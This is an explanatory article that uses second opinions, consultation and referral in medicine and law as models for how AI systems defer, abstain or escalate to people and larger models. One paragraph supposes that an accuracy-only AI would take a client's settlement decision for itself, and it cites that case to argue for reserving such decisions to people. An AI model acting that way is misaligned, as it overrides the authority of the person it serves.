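# Second Opinions and Consultation in Medicine and Law as Models for AI Deference

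## What are consultation, referral and second opinions, and what would it mean for an AI to defer?

Doctors and lawyers often face questions that someone else could answer better. Both professions have settled ways of bringing that person in, and rules about who stays responsible afterwards. People who build AI systems face a similar problem, because a system that answers questions or carries out tasks must sometimes defer to a person or a stronger model. Researchers have measured the professional practices mostly in medicine. Law offers mainly duties and procedures, with little data on how cases turned out.

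Suppose a woman of 50 shows her family doctor a dark, uneven mole. The doctor thinks it is probably harmless but isn't sure. Or suppose the owner of a small bakery receives a letter from a larger company claiming that his shop's name infringes its trademark. His lawyer has handled his lease and staff contracts for years but has never defended a trademark claim.

The family doctor can send a dermatologist a photograph of the mole and ask for an opinion. If the family doctor then decides what to do, this is a *consultation*. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* (2019) describes it as a request for an advisory opinion, which the requesting physician weighs along with other things, such as the patient's preferences. The bakery's lawyer also consults when she phones a trademark specialist to discuss the claim and continues to run the case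 herself.

In a *referral*, the doctor sends the woman to the dermatologist, who examines her, removes the mole if necessary and follows up. The dermatologist now manages the skin problem and is responsible for the care plan, but the Academy's policy requires her to get the family doctor's approval before treating anything outside the original request. The Academy calls handing over the whole patient a transfer of care, though in everyday use "referral" covers that too. The bakery's lawyer makes a referral when she hands the trademark claim over to the specialist. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.1 Competence* also allows her to study until she is competent, or to "associate" with an established lawyer, which means working on the case together.

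The distinction between consulting and referring is not always clear. For electronic requests, *Facilitators and barriers to implementing electronic referral and/or consultation systems* bases it on whether the doctors expect the specialist to see the patient. Pereira, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Consulting, Sharing Care, or Taking Over?*, treat the distinction as a spectrum. They place a palliative-care service on it according to which parts of care the specialist handles, who prescribes, how the clinicians communicate, who does the follow-up visits and who is the "most responsible practitioner".

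Now suppose the dermatologist recommends cutting out a wide area of skin. Before agreeing, the woman takes her records to another dermatologist for a *second opinion*. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, define this as a re-evaluation by a second, independent doctor from the same medical field. On that definition, the second dermatologist contributes another assessment but need not know more than the first.

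The bakery owner can do the same if his lawyer tells him to accept a settlement. Lawyers normally may not discuss a case with the other side's client without the consent of that client's lawyer, but the ban does not cover a lawyer with no part in the matter. In its *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* (2018), the Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA) concluded that such a lawyer may advise a client who already has a lawyer without notifying the current lawyer or asking permission. It reasoned in part that even a duty to give notice could discourage clients from seeking advice elsewhere.

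*Double reading* is a routine second review that happens even when nobody is in doubt or dissatisfied. After the dermatologist removes the mole, a laboratory puts a slice of it on a slide, and in some hospitals two pathologists read every slide of that kind. If they disagree, a third reader or an agreed procedure settles the disagreement, a step called arbitration. A law firm does something similar if a second partner reads every formal opinion before it goes out.

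### Four choices behind every practice

Each of these practices combines four choices that can vary separately: what triggers the second look, what the second person sees, who decides afterwards, and who pays.

The trigger may be the professional's own doubt (as with the mole), the client's wish, or a rule. Dutch patients who have received specialist care have a legal right to a second opinion, as Burger and colleagues explain, and the American Medical Association, in *Consultation, Referral & Second Opinions*, tells doctors to assure patients that they may seek one. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, note that many health insurers require second opinions to cut costs and eliminate ineffective treatment. The American Academy of Family Physicians objects to some mandatory consultations, calling it discriminatory to impose them on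 doctors because of their specialty or department without regard to each doctor's abilities. The trigger matters because it determines which cases reach a second professional. A doctor who is wrong but confident will never ask out of doubt, but a patient's unease or a rule might still prompt a consultation that catches the error.

The person giving a second opinion may see anything from a photograph to the patient herself. A pathologist may get the slide with or without the first reader's report, which saves time but may bias the second judgement towards the first. In Illinois, the bakery owner's second lawyer is not allowed to tell the first lawyer that he consulted her unless he agrees. Until then, the second lawyer has to work from whatever the owner brings her.

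After a consultation, the professional who asked for advice makes the decision. After a referral, the one who accepted the case decides, at least for the problem in question. A patient or client who gets a second opinion is free to follow either opinion. According to the Washington State Medical Association's *Second Opinions*, second-opinion physicians are also generally free to take over the care if the patient asks them to. Responsibility is harder to assign when clinicians share care. Experts at a symposium that Pereira and colleagues held in 2012 could not agree whether two clinicians can be "most responsible" at once, and some regulators recommend that there be only one at any time.

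Second opinions and consultations also take money and time. Basic insurance covers second opinions in the Netherlands, while the American Medical Association wants patients to find out about out-of-pocket costs beforehand. A Minnesota lawyer should ordinarily get the client's informed consent before hiring lawyers from outside the firm. A second opinion may delay treatment and takes another professional's time. How clinicians are paid can even change whether they consult or take over care. Pereira and colleagues describe two Canadian palliative-care teams that were regarded as consultation services but had gradually begun taking over patients' care, a shift that coincided with a move from salaries to fees for each service.

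### What an AI system can do with a case it may get wrong

An AI system *defers* when it hands over a decision, or follows another's judgement, instead of acting on its own. It *abstains* when it declines to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and includes partial forms, such as a hedged guess after "I can't answer". *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply that points out what is wrong with the question, while *Know Your Limits* excludes replies that merely reframe it.

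The closest professional match for abstention is a lawyer who turns down a case and suggests nobody else. Abstention differs from deferral mainly in what happens next. Doku (2026) notes in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that an abstaining system may fall back on a default, such as a standard ranking, whereas work on deferral usually assumes a human expert and models how well that expert performs. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between two ways of training in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. In "learning to reject", the system learns when to decline without any account of who takes the case, while in "learning to defer" it learns to choose between its own answer and an expert's, based on how often each is wrong and what the expert costs.

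Deferral to a person is therefore a form of referral. Either the machine or the person answers, without the other's input. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) objects that this wastes information. In its example, a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses. The machine has the vital signs, which narrow the four to two. The doctor has the patient's history, which narrows them to a different two, with one in common. Either alone is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better. Combining their information leaves only one diagnosis. The paper proposes "learning to ask", in which the system requests the expert's input and then gives the answer itself. This is consultation, and it counts as deference only so far as the system follows what the expert tells it.

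A system may also need to choose what information the expert sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses both an expert and an extra source of information for that expert, with a fee for each. For example, one specialist may be the better choice when the referral includes only the patient's record, but another may be better if adding a scan improves her judgement enough to cover its cost.

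When the other party is a model, engineers mostly use two arrangements, which *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) compares. In *routing*, software picks a suitable model before any model has answered, much as a clinic's front desk sends a patient to the right doctor. In *cascading*, a small, cheap model answers first, and the system sends the query to a larger one if that answer looks unreliable. A cascade resembles a second opinion in which the second doctor takes over the case, except that the system's own check triggers it rather than the patient's request.

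Developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, make the same distinction between consultation and referral under new names. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* separates "handoffs", where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from "agents as tools", where a managing agent calls on specialists but keeps ownership of the reply. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes nearly pure consultation. A smaller model runs the task and, when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve, asks a larger one, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop and never writes to the user. This design involves all four choices. The smaller model decides when to ask, up to a cap that the developer can set. The larger model receives the full conversation, including the result of every tool call, according to Anthropic's documentation. The smaller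 model then continues the task, and the developer pays the larger model's rate only for the advice.

| What the system does | Who gives the final answer | Closest professional practice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Nobody, unless someone else picks up the case | Declining a case without a referral |
| Defers to a person | The person | Referral |
| Asks a person, then answers | The system | Consultation |
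| Routes to a model before any answer exists | The chosen model | Front-desk triage |
| Escalates to a larger model after a first attempt | The larger model | Second opinion, then a change of doctor |
| Asks a stronger model for advice, then continues | The first model | Consultation |

### Deferring for accuracy and deferring for authority

The family doctor follows the dermatologist's view of the mole because dermatologists know more about moles and are more likely to be right. This is deferring for accuracy. Doctors also defer for authority. If the woman refuses the operation both doctors advise, they go along with her because a patient who is capable of deciding has the right to refuse treatment, even though the doctors are better judges of skin cancer.

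Professional rules for lawyers make this distinction explicit. The bakery owner lets his lawyer choose which motions to file because she understands procedure and he does not, but he decides whether to settle. The North Carolina State Bar's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on settlement and, in a criminal case, on the plea, on waiving a jury and on whether to testify. In the wording of the official comment, clients normally "defer" to their lawyers' skill on technical and tactical matters, and lawyers usually "defer" to clients on expense and on concern for other people whom the case might harm.

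Deference for accuracy has no point when the party deferring is the better judge, but deference for authority still applies. A lawyer who is certain that her client should settle, for example, must still tell the other side that he refuses.

This matters for AI because the usual mathematics covers only accuracy. Soen and colleagues want a system to minimise a quantity that contains the model's errors, the expert's errors and the cost of calling the expert, but no term for anyone's right to decide. A system that only minimised this quantity would keep the settlement decision for itself once it predicted trial outcomes better than the bakery owner could. A designer who wants the owner to decide has to add that separately, for instance as a list of decisions that always go to him.

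Authority has limits, and the person who holds it can delegate it. A North Carolina lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, even if the client wants to. The client may authorise specific actions in advance, so that the lawyer does not have to ask before each one. The client may revoke that permission at any time.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Deferring for the sake of accuracy requires a way to measure how accurate a judge is, and a single percentage isn't enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people with a worrying mole visit their family doctors and 20 of them have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

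| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor refers | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Doctor does not refer | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the doctors refer, which here is 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom they correctly don't refer, which is 931 of 980, or 95%. The doctors are right in 949 cases out of 1,000. But a doctor who never referred anyone would miss every melanoma and still be right in 980.

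*Positive predictive value* is the share of referred patients who have the disease. Here it is 18 of 67, about 27%. Nearly three referrals in four are false alarms, despite good sensitivity and specificity, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. If the doctors saw 1,000 people of whom 200 had melanoma, with the same sensitivity and specificity, they would refer 180 of those and 40 others, and the predictive value would rise to 82%. Predictive value depends on which patients the doctors see as much as on their skill. The practical meaning of a referral threshold, the estimated risk above which a doctor passes a case on, depends on both in the same way.

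*Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches actual outcomes. A doctor who gives each of the 67 referred patients a 27% chance of melanoma is well calibrated for that group, since 18 of them have it. One who says 80% is badly overconfident. A doctor who told all 1,000 patients that their risk was 2% would also be perfectly calibrated, because 20 of them have melanoma, but those estimates would be no help in choosing whom to refer. For that, the estimates must also rank the patients usefully. Doku formalizes this requirement for a system that acts only above a confidence threshold. Wherever the designer sets the threshold, the system must be right at least as often on cases above it as on cases in any band just below it.

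## Do doctors ask for help when they need it?

Some doctors don't ask for help because they feel sure of a judgment that is wrong. They need a better sense of their own accuracy, or a rule for when to ask that doesn't rely on it. Others suspect an error but keep quiet because a colleague is busy or the question might look foolish. These doctors need someone they can easily ask.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

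Much of the research on the first failure builds on an experiment that Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues published in 2013. They recruited 118 general internists (doctors who treat a broad range of illness in adults) from across the United States and gave each four written cases, two easier and two harder. *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of the Harvard medical institutions, describes one of each. In the easier case, a man of 60 had three weeks of cramping pain in the lower abdomen, with weight loss, anaemia and a positive test for hidden blood. In the harder one, a man of 68 had fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulder pain when he raised his arms, but no swollen joints.

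The doctors received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they named any further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials.

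The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence barely changed, falling from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, though they may not have meant 6.4 as a 64% chance of being right.

Doctors' requests for help depended more on their confidence than on their need. According to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. Doctors requested more reference materials for harder cases, but generally not more tests or consultations. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out".

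The doctors looked more things up when a case was harder, which complicates that verdict because it means they noticed at least some of the difficulty. Looking something up takes none of a colleague's time and avoids the risk that the colleague will think less of them for asking. It is also unclear how much a colleague could have helped. With accuracy at 5.8%, a second general internist would usually have been wrong too, so a specialist or another test would have been more useful.

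The mismatch between confidence and accuracy extends beyond these four cases. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration, and found that confidence seldom matched accuracy, whatever the clinicians' experience. Experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. But clinicians also grew more confident when they received extra patient information that had no diagnostic value. In experiments with family doctors, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) found that those who were very confident of their first diagnosis searched for less information, weighed it with more bias and changed their minds less often.

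Still, doctors have some sense of when they are wrong. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave eight written cases to each of 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) in the Netherlands and the United States. The residents were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. Yet this made little difference to whether they wanted help. They would have liked further resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

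If a hospital used the wish for help as a test for error, as a family doctor's referral is a test for melanoma, it would miss 32% of the wrong diagnoses (a sensitivity of 68%) and recheck 59% of the correct ones (a specificity of 41%). A supervisor also couldn't find the weaker residents by looking for the less confident ones, because average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy across residents.

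### Feedback and second looks

In the CRICO interview, Meyer attributes this to doctors rarely finding out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get constant feedback and learn to calibrate themselves, whereas a doctor may diagnose a difficult patient and never hear what happened. If a lack of feedback is the problem, telling doctors the right answer should help.

Feedback improves doctors' calibration on easy cases. Nederhand and colleagues gave doctors and medical students feedback on three cases and found them better calibrated on the next three. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) used harder cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 12 cases to 69 first-year residents in general practice, who scored 0.42 out of 1 on average, and showed about half of them the correct diagnosis after each case. Feedback did not improve calibration.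 The residents who received it were about as overconfident as the others when they were wrong, and more underconfident when they were right.

Kuhn and colleagues suspect that seeing their mistakes made the residents lower their confidence on all cases. They think the earlier success may also have come from a similar uniform change in confidence. A doctor who learns that he is nearly always right on easy cases can give every case the same high rating. Like the doctor who told every patient that the risk of melanoma was 2%, he would be well calibrated but no better at choosing which patients to ask for help with.

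More detailed feedback seems to have the same limit. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 125 Dutch medical students starting clinical work diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. They were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, to learn only whether each answer was right, or to receive an explanation as well. On ten new X-rays, accuracy was 49% without feedback, 65% with right-or-wrong feedback and 68% with explanations. On the easy images, confidence accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy without feedback and 22% after explanations. On the difficult images, it accounted for 1% in both groups. Only two of the test images were difficult, so this is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with Kuhn's findings. The students may also have become better at reading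 X-rays without becoming better at judging their own accuracy.

Doctors who recheck their own work instead of asking for help may still miss most of their errors. Researchers in Hamilton, Ontario, had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases quickly and then invited them to reconsider every case and change any diagnosis they liked. The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. They tended to change their weaker diagnoses, which had scored 0.64 out of 2 on average, against 1.25 for the ones they kept. But they left about 130 of 158 completely wrong diagnoses unchanged, and the average score for the whole set rose only from 1.20 to 1.22.

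The researchers blamed missing knowledge. A resident who knew the disease had usually recognised it the first time, and one who didn't know it could not work it out by thinking longer. The residents could not look anything up or ask anyone. The result is therefore a fair argument for consultation, since a colleague may have knowledge that reflection can't supply. Beginners may not benefit at all from a second look at their own work. The medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they switched, they were as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one.

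### Written cases and real patients

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases, as did 57% of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed. Doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. In one of the reviewed studies, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Other studies found that busy shifts and interruptions lower confidence. If doctors are less confident with real patients than with written cases, they may also be more willing to ask for help. The stakes are also higher with real patients, and doctors can wait a few days to see whether a treatment works, which isn't possible with a written case.

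Meyer's mix of cases was also unusual, because half were so hard that almost everyone got them wrong. The 5.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often internists are right about difficult patients in general.

Other differences suggest that doctors may ask for help less often in practice than in an online experiment, where requesting a second opinion is free and bothers nobody. Doctors who don't want one under those conditions seem unlikely to phone a busy specialist, although they also had little reason to ask in the experiment because they wouldn't receive any actual advice.

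Studies of real patients often lack a measure of accuracy. Twenty of the studies in the Oxford review did not report it, mostly because the researchers had no established diagnosis to compare with the doctor's. They could record how confident doctors were and what they ordered, but not how often a doctor who asked nobody was wrong. The results on how confidence affects asking for help are also mixed. Less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, for example, but one study linked higher confidence to more referrals to other departments, perhaps because a doctor who is sure that the problem lies in the heart knows to refer the patient to cardiology. The experiments are good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to error, but much weaker evidence of how many errors go unchecked in a working hospital.

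### Noticing but not asking

Surveys of working clinicians show the second failure more directly. *Informal peer diagnostic second opinion* (Miyagami, Auerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 338 hospitalists, clinicians who care for hospital inpatients, at 13 American hospitals. Of these, 97.3% believed that a colleague's second opinion makes diagnosis more accurate, but only 51.5% said they routinely sought one when they were unsure. A conference summary of the same survey, *Informal Peer Diagnostic Second Opinion* (Auerbach, Dalal and colleagues), reports that 15.1% rarely or never did. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the question was about cases in which the hospitalists already felt uncertain.

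The most common obstacles to asking for help were lack of time (64.3%) and fear of bothering a colleague (56.6%), and 43% had trouble working out whom to ask. Few doubted that the advice was valuable.

Concerns about reputation can also discourage doctors from asking for help. Of the hospitalists, 30% named a feeling of professional vulnerability as a barrier to asking, even though 98.2% felt psychologically safe discussing uncertainty. Perhaps people who are comfortable admitting doubt in general still hesitate to ask a particular colleague a particular question. Less experienced hospitalists mentioned vulnerability more often than the others (39.2% against 26.8%).

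Doctors in training have more to lose, because the person they would ask is often the person who assesses them. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn at work, reports that they worry about losing trust, autonomy or reputation, getting a bad evaluation, and comparing poorly with their peers. Trainees are less likely to call again after a supervisor complains about a call. These pressures may matter only in borderline cases, where the trainee isn't sure the problem justifies a call and has to decide whether to ask. Trainees ask more questions when supervisors are approachable or say clearly beforehand when they want to hear from them.

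Making peers easier to reach could remove some of these obstacles. *Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, describes a randomised trial in which primary care clinicians received colleagues' views through a digital system. The input raised their confidence in highly uncertain cases. That is a benefit only if the diagnosis also improved. Aiyer and colleagues warn that raising clinicians' confidence without regard to accuracy may make overconfidence worse.

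### How much depends on the doctor

The use of consultation varies widely in hospital records. *Describing Variability of Inpatient Consultation Practices* (Kachman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) examined 6,153 short admissions to the University of Chicago's general medicine wards under 69 senior doctors. The quarter with the most consultations averaged 3.5 per admission, and the quarter with the fewest averaged 0.6. These appear to be quarters of admissions, not of doctors, which would mean the gap overstates how much doctors' habits differ. Sicker patients and longer stays account for some of the gap.

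When the researchers allowed for such differences, hospitalists who worked without trainees still called about 9% more consultations than those who led a teaching team. The researchers suggest that hospitalists without trainees had less time to think a problem through, or that a team with several doctors can answer more of its own questions. In the same analysis, doctors who said work intruded on their personal lives called 8% fewer consultations, possibly because they were spending longer with patients and working things out themselves.

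A heavy workload may therefore make doctors more likely to request a formal consultation but less likely to ask a peer to think a case over. A formal consultation passes some of the work to a specialist, while asking a peer passes on much less of it. The hospitalists in the 2026 survey named time as their main reason for not asking peers.

Some of the variation has no obvious link to the chance of error. Patients over 75 received 19% fewer consultations than those under 49, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, received 12% fewer than those on Medicare, which mainly covers the elderly. These gaps persisted after adjustment for other illnesses. Consultations per admission also fell by 45% between 2011 and 2015, although patients were becoming more complex, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a similar fall in doctors' need for advice. Kachman and colleagues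 suspect that pressure to shorten stays moved some consultations to outpatient clinics. They had no data on patient outcomes, so they could not tell whether doctors who consulted often asked for too much help or the others asked for too little.

For *Examining the variation in GPs' referral practice* (2014), Ringberg, Fleten and Førde had 44 Norwegian family doctors fill in a questionnaire immediately after each of about 100 consecutive consultations. The quarter who referred least sent fewer than 10% of their patients to specialists, while the quarter who referred most sent more than 16%. Frequent referrers said they wanted "to avoid overlooking anything" in 32.7% of their referrals, compared with 11.9% for infrequent referrers. They also cited easy access to a specialist more often (17.8% compared with 5.3%), though that difference just missed statistical significance.

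Hardly any of the GPs admitted to referring patients to lighten their workload, but a doctor might be reluctant to tick that box. Female GPs gave a lack of knowledge as a reason for 26% of their referrals, and male GPs for 14.6%. We can't tell from the questionnaire whether the women knew less about those problems or the men were less willing to admit they didn't know enough.

Psychologists call part of this difference *uncertainty tolerance*, meaning how well a person copes with not knowing. Yap, Johanesen and Walsh note in *Moderators uncertainty tolerance (UT) in healthcare* (2023) that clinicians who cope badly may order too many tests, admit patients just for observation, or refer them unnecessarily. Tom Sequist, a Harvard internist whom CRICO also interviewed, described a similar pattern in emergency departments, where risk-averse doctors admit more patients with chest pain than risk-tolerant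 doctors do.

A doctor with a high tolerance for uncertainty may also become complacent. Researchers disagree about whether this tolerance is a fixed trait or a state that changes with circumstances. If it is a trait, a hospital can mainly adjust for each doctor's habits, for instance by showing doctors how often they ask for help compared with their colleagues. If it is a state, changing the workload or the supervision might change who asks.

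### Informal advice

The Chicago figures count only consultations that left a note in the patient's record. Doctors also ask each other many questions in corridors and by phone. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, define a *curbside consultation* as a question that a specialist answers without seeing the patient. They say doctors have no agreed best practice for these consultations and usually learn by watching others. In a 1998 survey, *Curbside Consultation Practices and Attitudes Among Primary Care Physicians and Medical Subspecialists*, primary care doctors reported obtaining an average of 3.2 curbside consultations in the previous week. They mostly used them to choose tests and treatments, and to find out whether the patient needed a formal consultation.

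A quick question avoids much of the delay and formality that discourage doctors from asking, but the specialist knows only what the asker tells her. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) tested how much this matters at a public hospital in Denver. According to NEJM Clinician, a hospitalist first answered an informal question about a patient. If the asking doctor agreed, a different hospitalist carried out a formal consultation on the same patient within a few hours. The two hospitalists then compared what they had learned.

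The informal account was inaccurate or incomplete in 51% of the 47 cases. The formal consultation led to different advice for 60% of the patients, and at least a third of those changes were major. Some of the disagreement would have arisen anyway, because two doctors who see the same patient often differ. The study was also limited to one hospital, with 18 hospitalists. But the faulty information is still a problem. Senior doctors supplied it as well as residents, and the lead author told Today's Hospitalist, a trade magazine, that there was no way to predict when it would happen. A consultant who examines the patient may find a symptom that the first doctor overlooked and so could not mention in a corridor.

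## How is a referral threshold set?

Doctors who judged every patient's risk perfectly would still refer at different rates if they disagreed about how much risk justifies a referral. A doctor who refers at a 1% chance of cancer will send many more patients than one who waits for 5%. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for setting the threshold for giving a treatment, and the same reasoning applies to referral.

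### From benefits and harms to a percentage

The derivation, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, starts from four possible outcomes. The patient has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor acts or doesn't. Each outcome gets a score for how well it turns out for the patient. For the woman with the mole, the scores might look like this, with 100 as the best possible result:

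| | Melanoma | No melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor refers | 80 | 99 |
| Doctor does not refer | 48 | 100 |

If she has melanoma, a referral raises her score from 48 to 80, a net benefit (B) of 32. If she doesn't have it, a referral lowers her score from 100 to 99, a net harm (H) of 1, because she worries for a fortnight and ends up with a small scar.

The doctor doesn't know which column she is in. If her chance of melanoma is p, a referral brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. At the threshold the two are equal:

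p × B = (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) = H, and therefore

p = H / (B + H)

With these scores the threshold is 1/33, or about 3%. The doctor should refer the woman if her risk is higher than that and otherwise not.

The formula also works backwards. A threshold of p implies that the benefit is (1 − p)/p times the harm:

| Threshold | Implied ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|
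| 5% | 19 |
| 3% | about 32 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |

Anyone who sets a threshold of 3% is therefore treating one timely diagnosis as worth about 32 unnecessary referrals, whether or not they realize it. The formula does not include the disease's prevalence, which affects how many patients exceed the threshold but not where the threshold should be.

The threshold also depends on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If the mole is on the woman's face and she counts the harm of a needless biopsy as 2 instead of 1, her threshold rises to 2/34, or nearly 6%.

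In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer allowed for a test as well as a treatment, which is closer to what most referrals involve. This gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Between the two, she tests, and above the upper one, she treats without testing. The lower threshold is the one that matters for referral. The simple formula also assumes that the specialist is always right, and a fuller version would account for the specialist's errors.

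Doctors have made little use of the formula. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that people try to avoid regret as well as weighing expected gains against expected losses. Another is that doctors sometimes apply the formula to the wrong probability. A patient who has had a blood clot in a leg certainly has the condition, so the formula should use the probability of another clot. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of new clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treatment is then worthwhile once the risk of a new clot exceeds 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 0.8. Many guidelines call a five-year risk above 30% high and a risk of 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not establish how anyone had calculated those limits.

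### England's 3% rule

England's threshold for urgent cancer referrals also came from judgement rather than calculation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the health service's guidelines, lowered it from 5% to 3% in 2015. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, attribute the new figure to clinical consensus. The aim was to diagnose more cancers in good time without overburdening the health service or causing patients needless anxiety. Under the formula, the change implies that a timely diagnosis is worth about 32 unnecessary referrals, up from 19. In Pulse Today's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, a critic objected that the panel had offered no "cogent argument" for a 3% threshold that relied on simple combinations of symptoms.

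NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) lists symptoms and test results that call for an urgent referral, such as difficulty swallowing, or unexplained coughing up of blood in people aged 40 or over, so GPs don't have to calculate a percentage for each patient. It scores moles on a points system. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each, while a diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. GPs should refer at three points or more, so a mole that is irregular in both shape and colour qualifies. NICE's *2024 exceptional surveillance of suspected cancer* mentions exceptions to the percentage threshold for children, young people and certain tests.

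### What a lower threshold would cost

In *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) estimated how many more patients would qualify for referral if NICE lowered its threshold below 3%. They searched the 2016 records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for symptoms and test results that pointed to any of 11 common cancers, and counted how many patients reached each level of risk.

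| Suspected cancer | 3% or more | 2% or more | 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 5,407 | 5,672 | 6,901 |
| Prostate | 894 | 1,046 | 1,126 |
| Lung | 833 | 991 | 3,306 |
| Kidney | 263 | 263 | 961 |
| Oesophagus or stomach | 211 | 249 | 5,044 |
| All 11 cancers | 8,576 | 9,291 | 19,517 |

Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would make 8% more patients eligible for urgent investigation. For a threshold of 1%, Moore and colleagues report an increase of 136%, but their rates (5,682 per 100,000 patients at 3% and 12,932 at 1%) imply 128%. The percentages differ because they calculated the 136% from a 3% total of 8,261, which leaves out patients referred after a positive primary care test. GPs can use these tests for bowel, lung and ovarian cancer when a patient's symptoms put them below 3%. Including these patients raises the total to 8,576, which Moore and colleagues used for the 8% figure.

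The totals also count some people more than once, because a finding such as anaemia can raise suspicion of several cancers. The number of different people with a qualifying symptom or result rises from 6,898 at 3% to 10,649 at 1%, a 54% increase. Each suspected cancer may still need its own investigation, so the larger increase in the totals is the better guide to the work involved.

Much of that work would fall on endoscopy services. Suspected cancers of the oesophagus and stomach would increase about 24-fold and make up 44% of the additional cases. GPs have no simple test to sort these patients first, so they would all need an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat.

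These counts are probably too low, especially at 1% and 2%, because GPs record some symptoms only as free text, which researchers cannot see. GPs also don't refer everyone who qualifies. In 2016–17 they made 4,601 urgent referrals per 100,000 people for these cancers, about a fifth fewer than the guideline would have allowed. NICE's recommendations are not mandatory, and GPs may weigh a patient's other circumstances.

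The benefits of a lower threshold are harder to estimate than the costs. Of every 1,000 people referred with a risk between 2% and 3%, 20 to 30 would have cancer, but some would have received a diagnosis soon afterwards anyway. Moore, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of ‘Low-Risk but Not No-Risk’ Features of Cancer*, checked how often a lower threshold would have led to an earlier referral. They took the 8,616 cases in which a patient had reached the 3% level and searched the previous year's records for weaker signs of the same cancer. Only 4.2% had shown a sign in the 2% band and 13.3% had shown one in the 1% band, typically about four and six months earlier, respectively. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the share with a sign in the 1% band was 30.7%.

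Most patients, then, did not progress from weak signs to strong ones in a way that GPs could have acted on. But the study had no data on who turned out to have cancer. It also left out people whose cancer never produced a strong sign before diagnosis, and they might gain the most from a lower threshold.

### Average risk and individual risk

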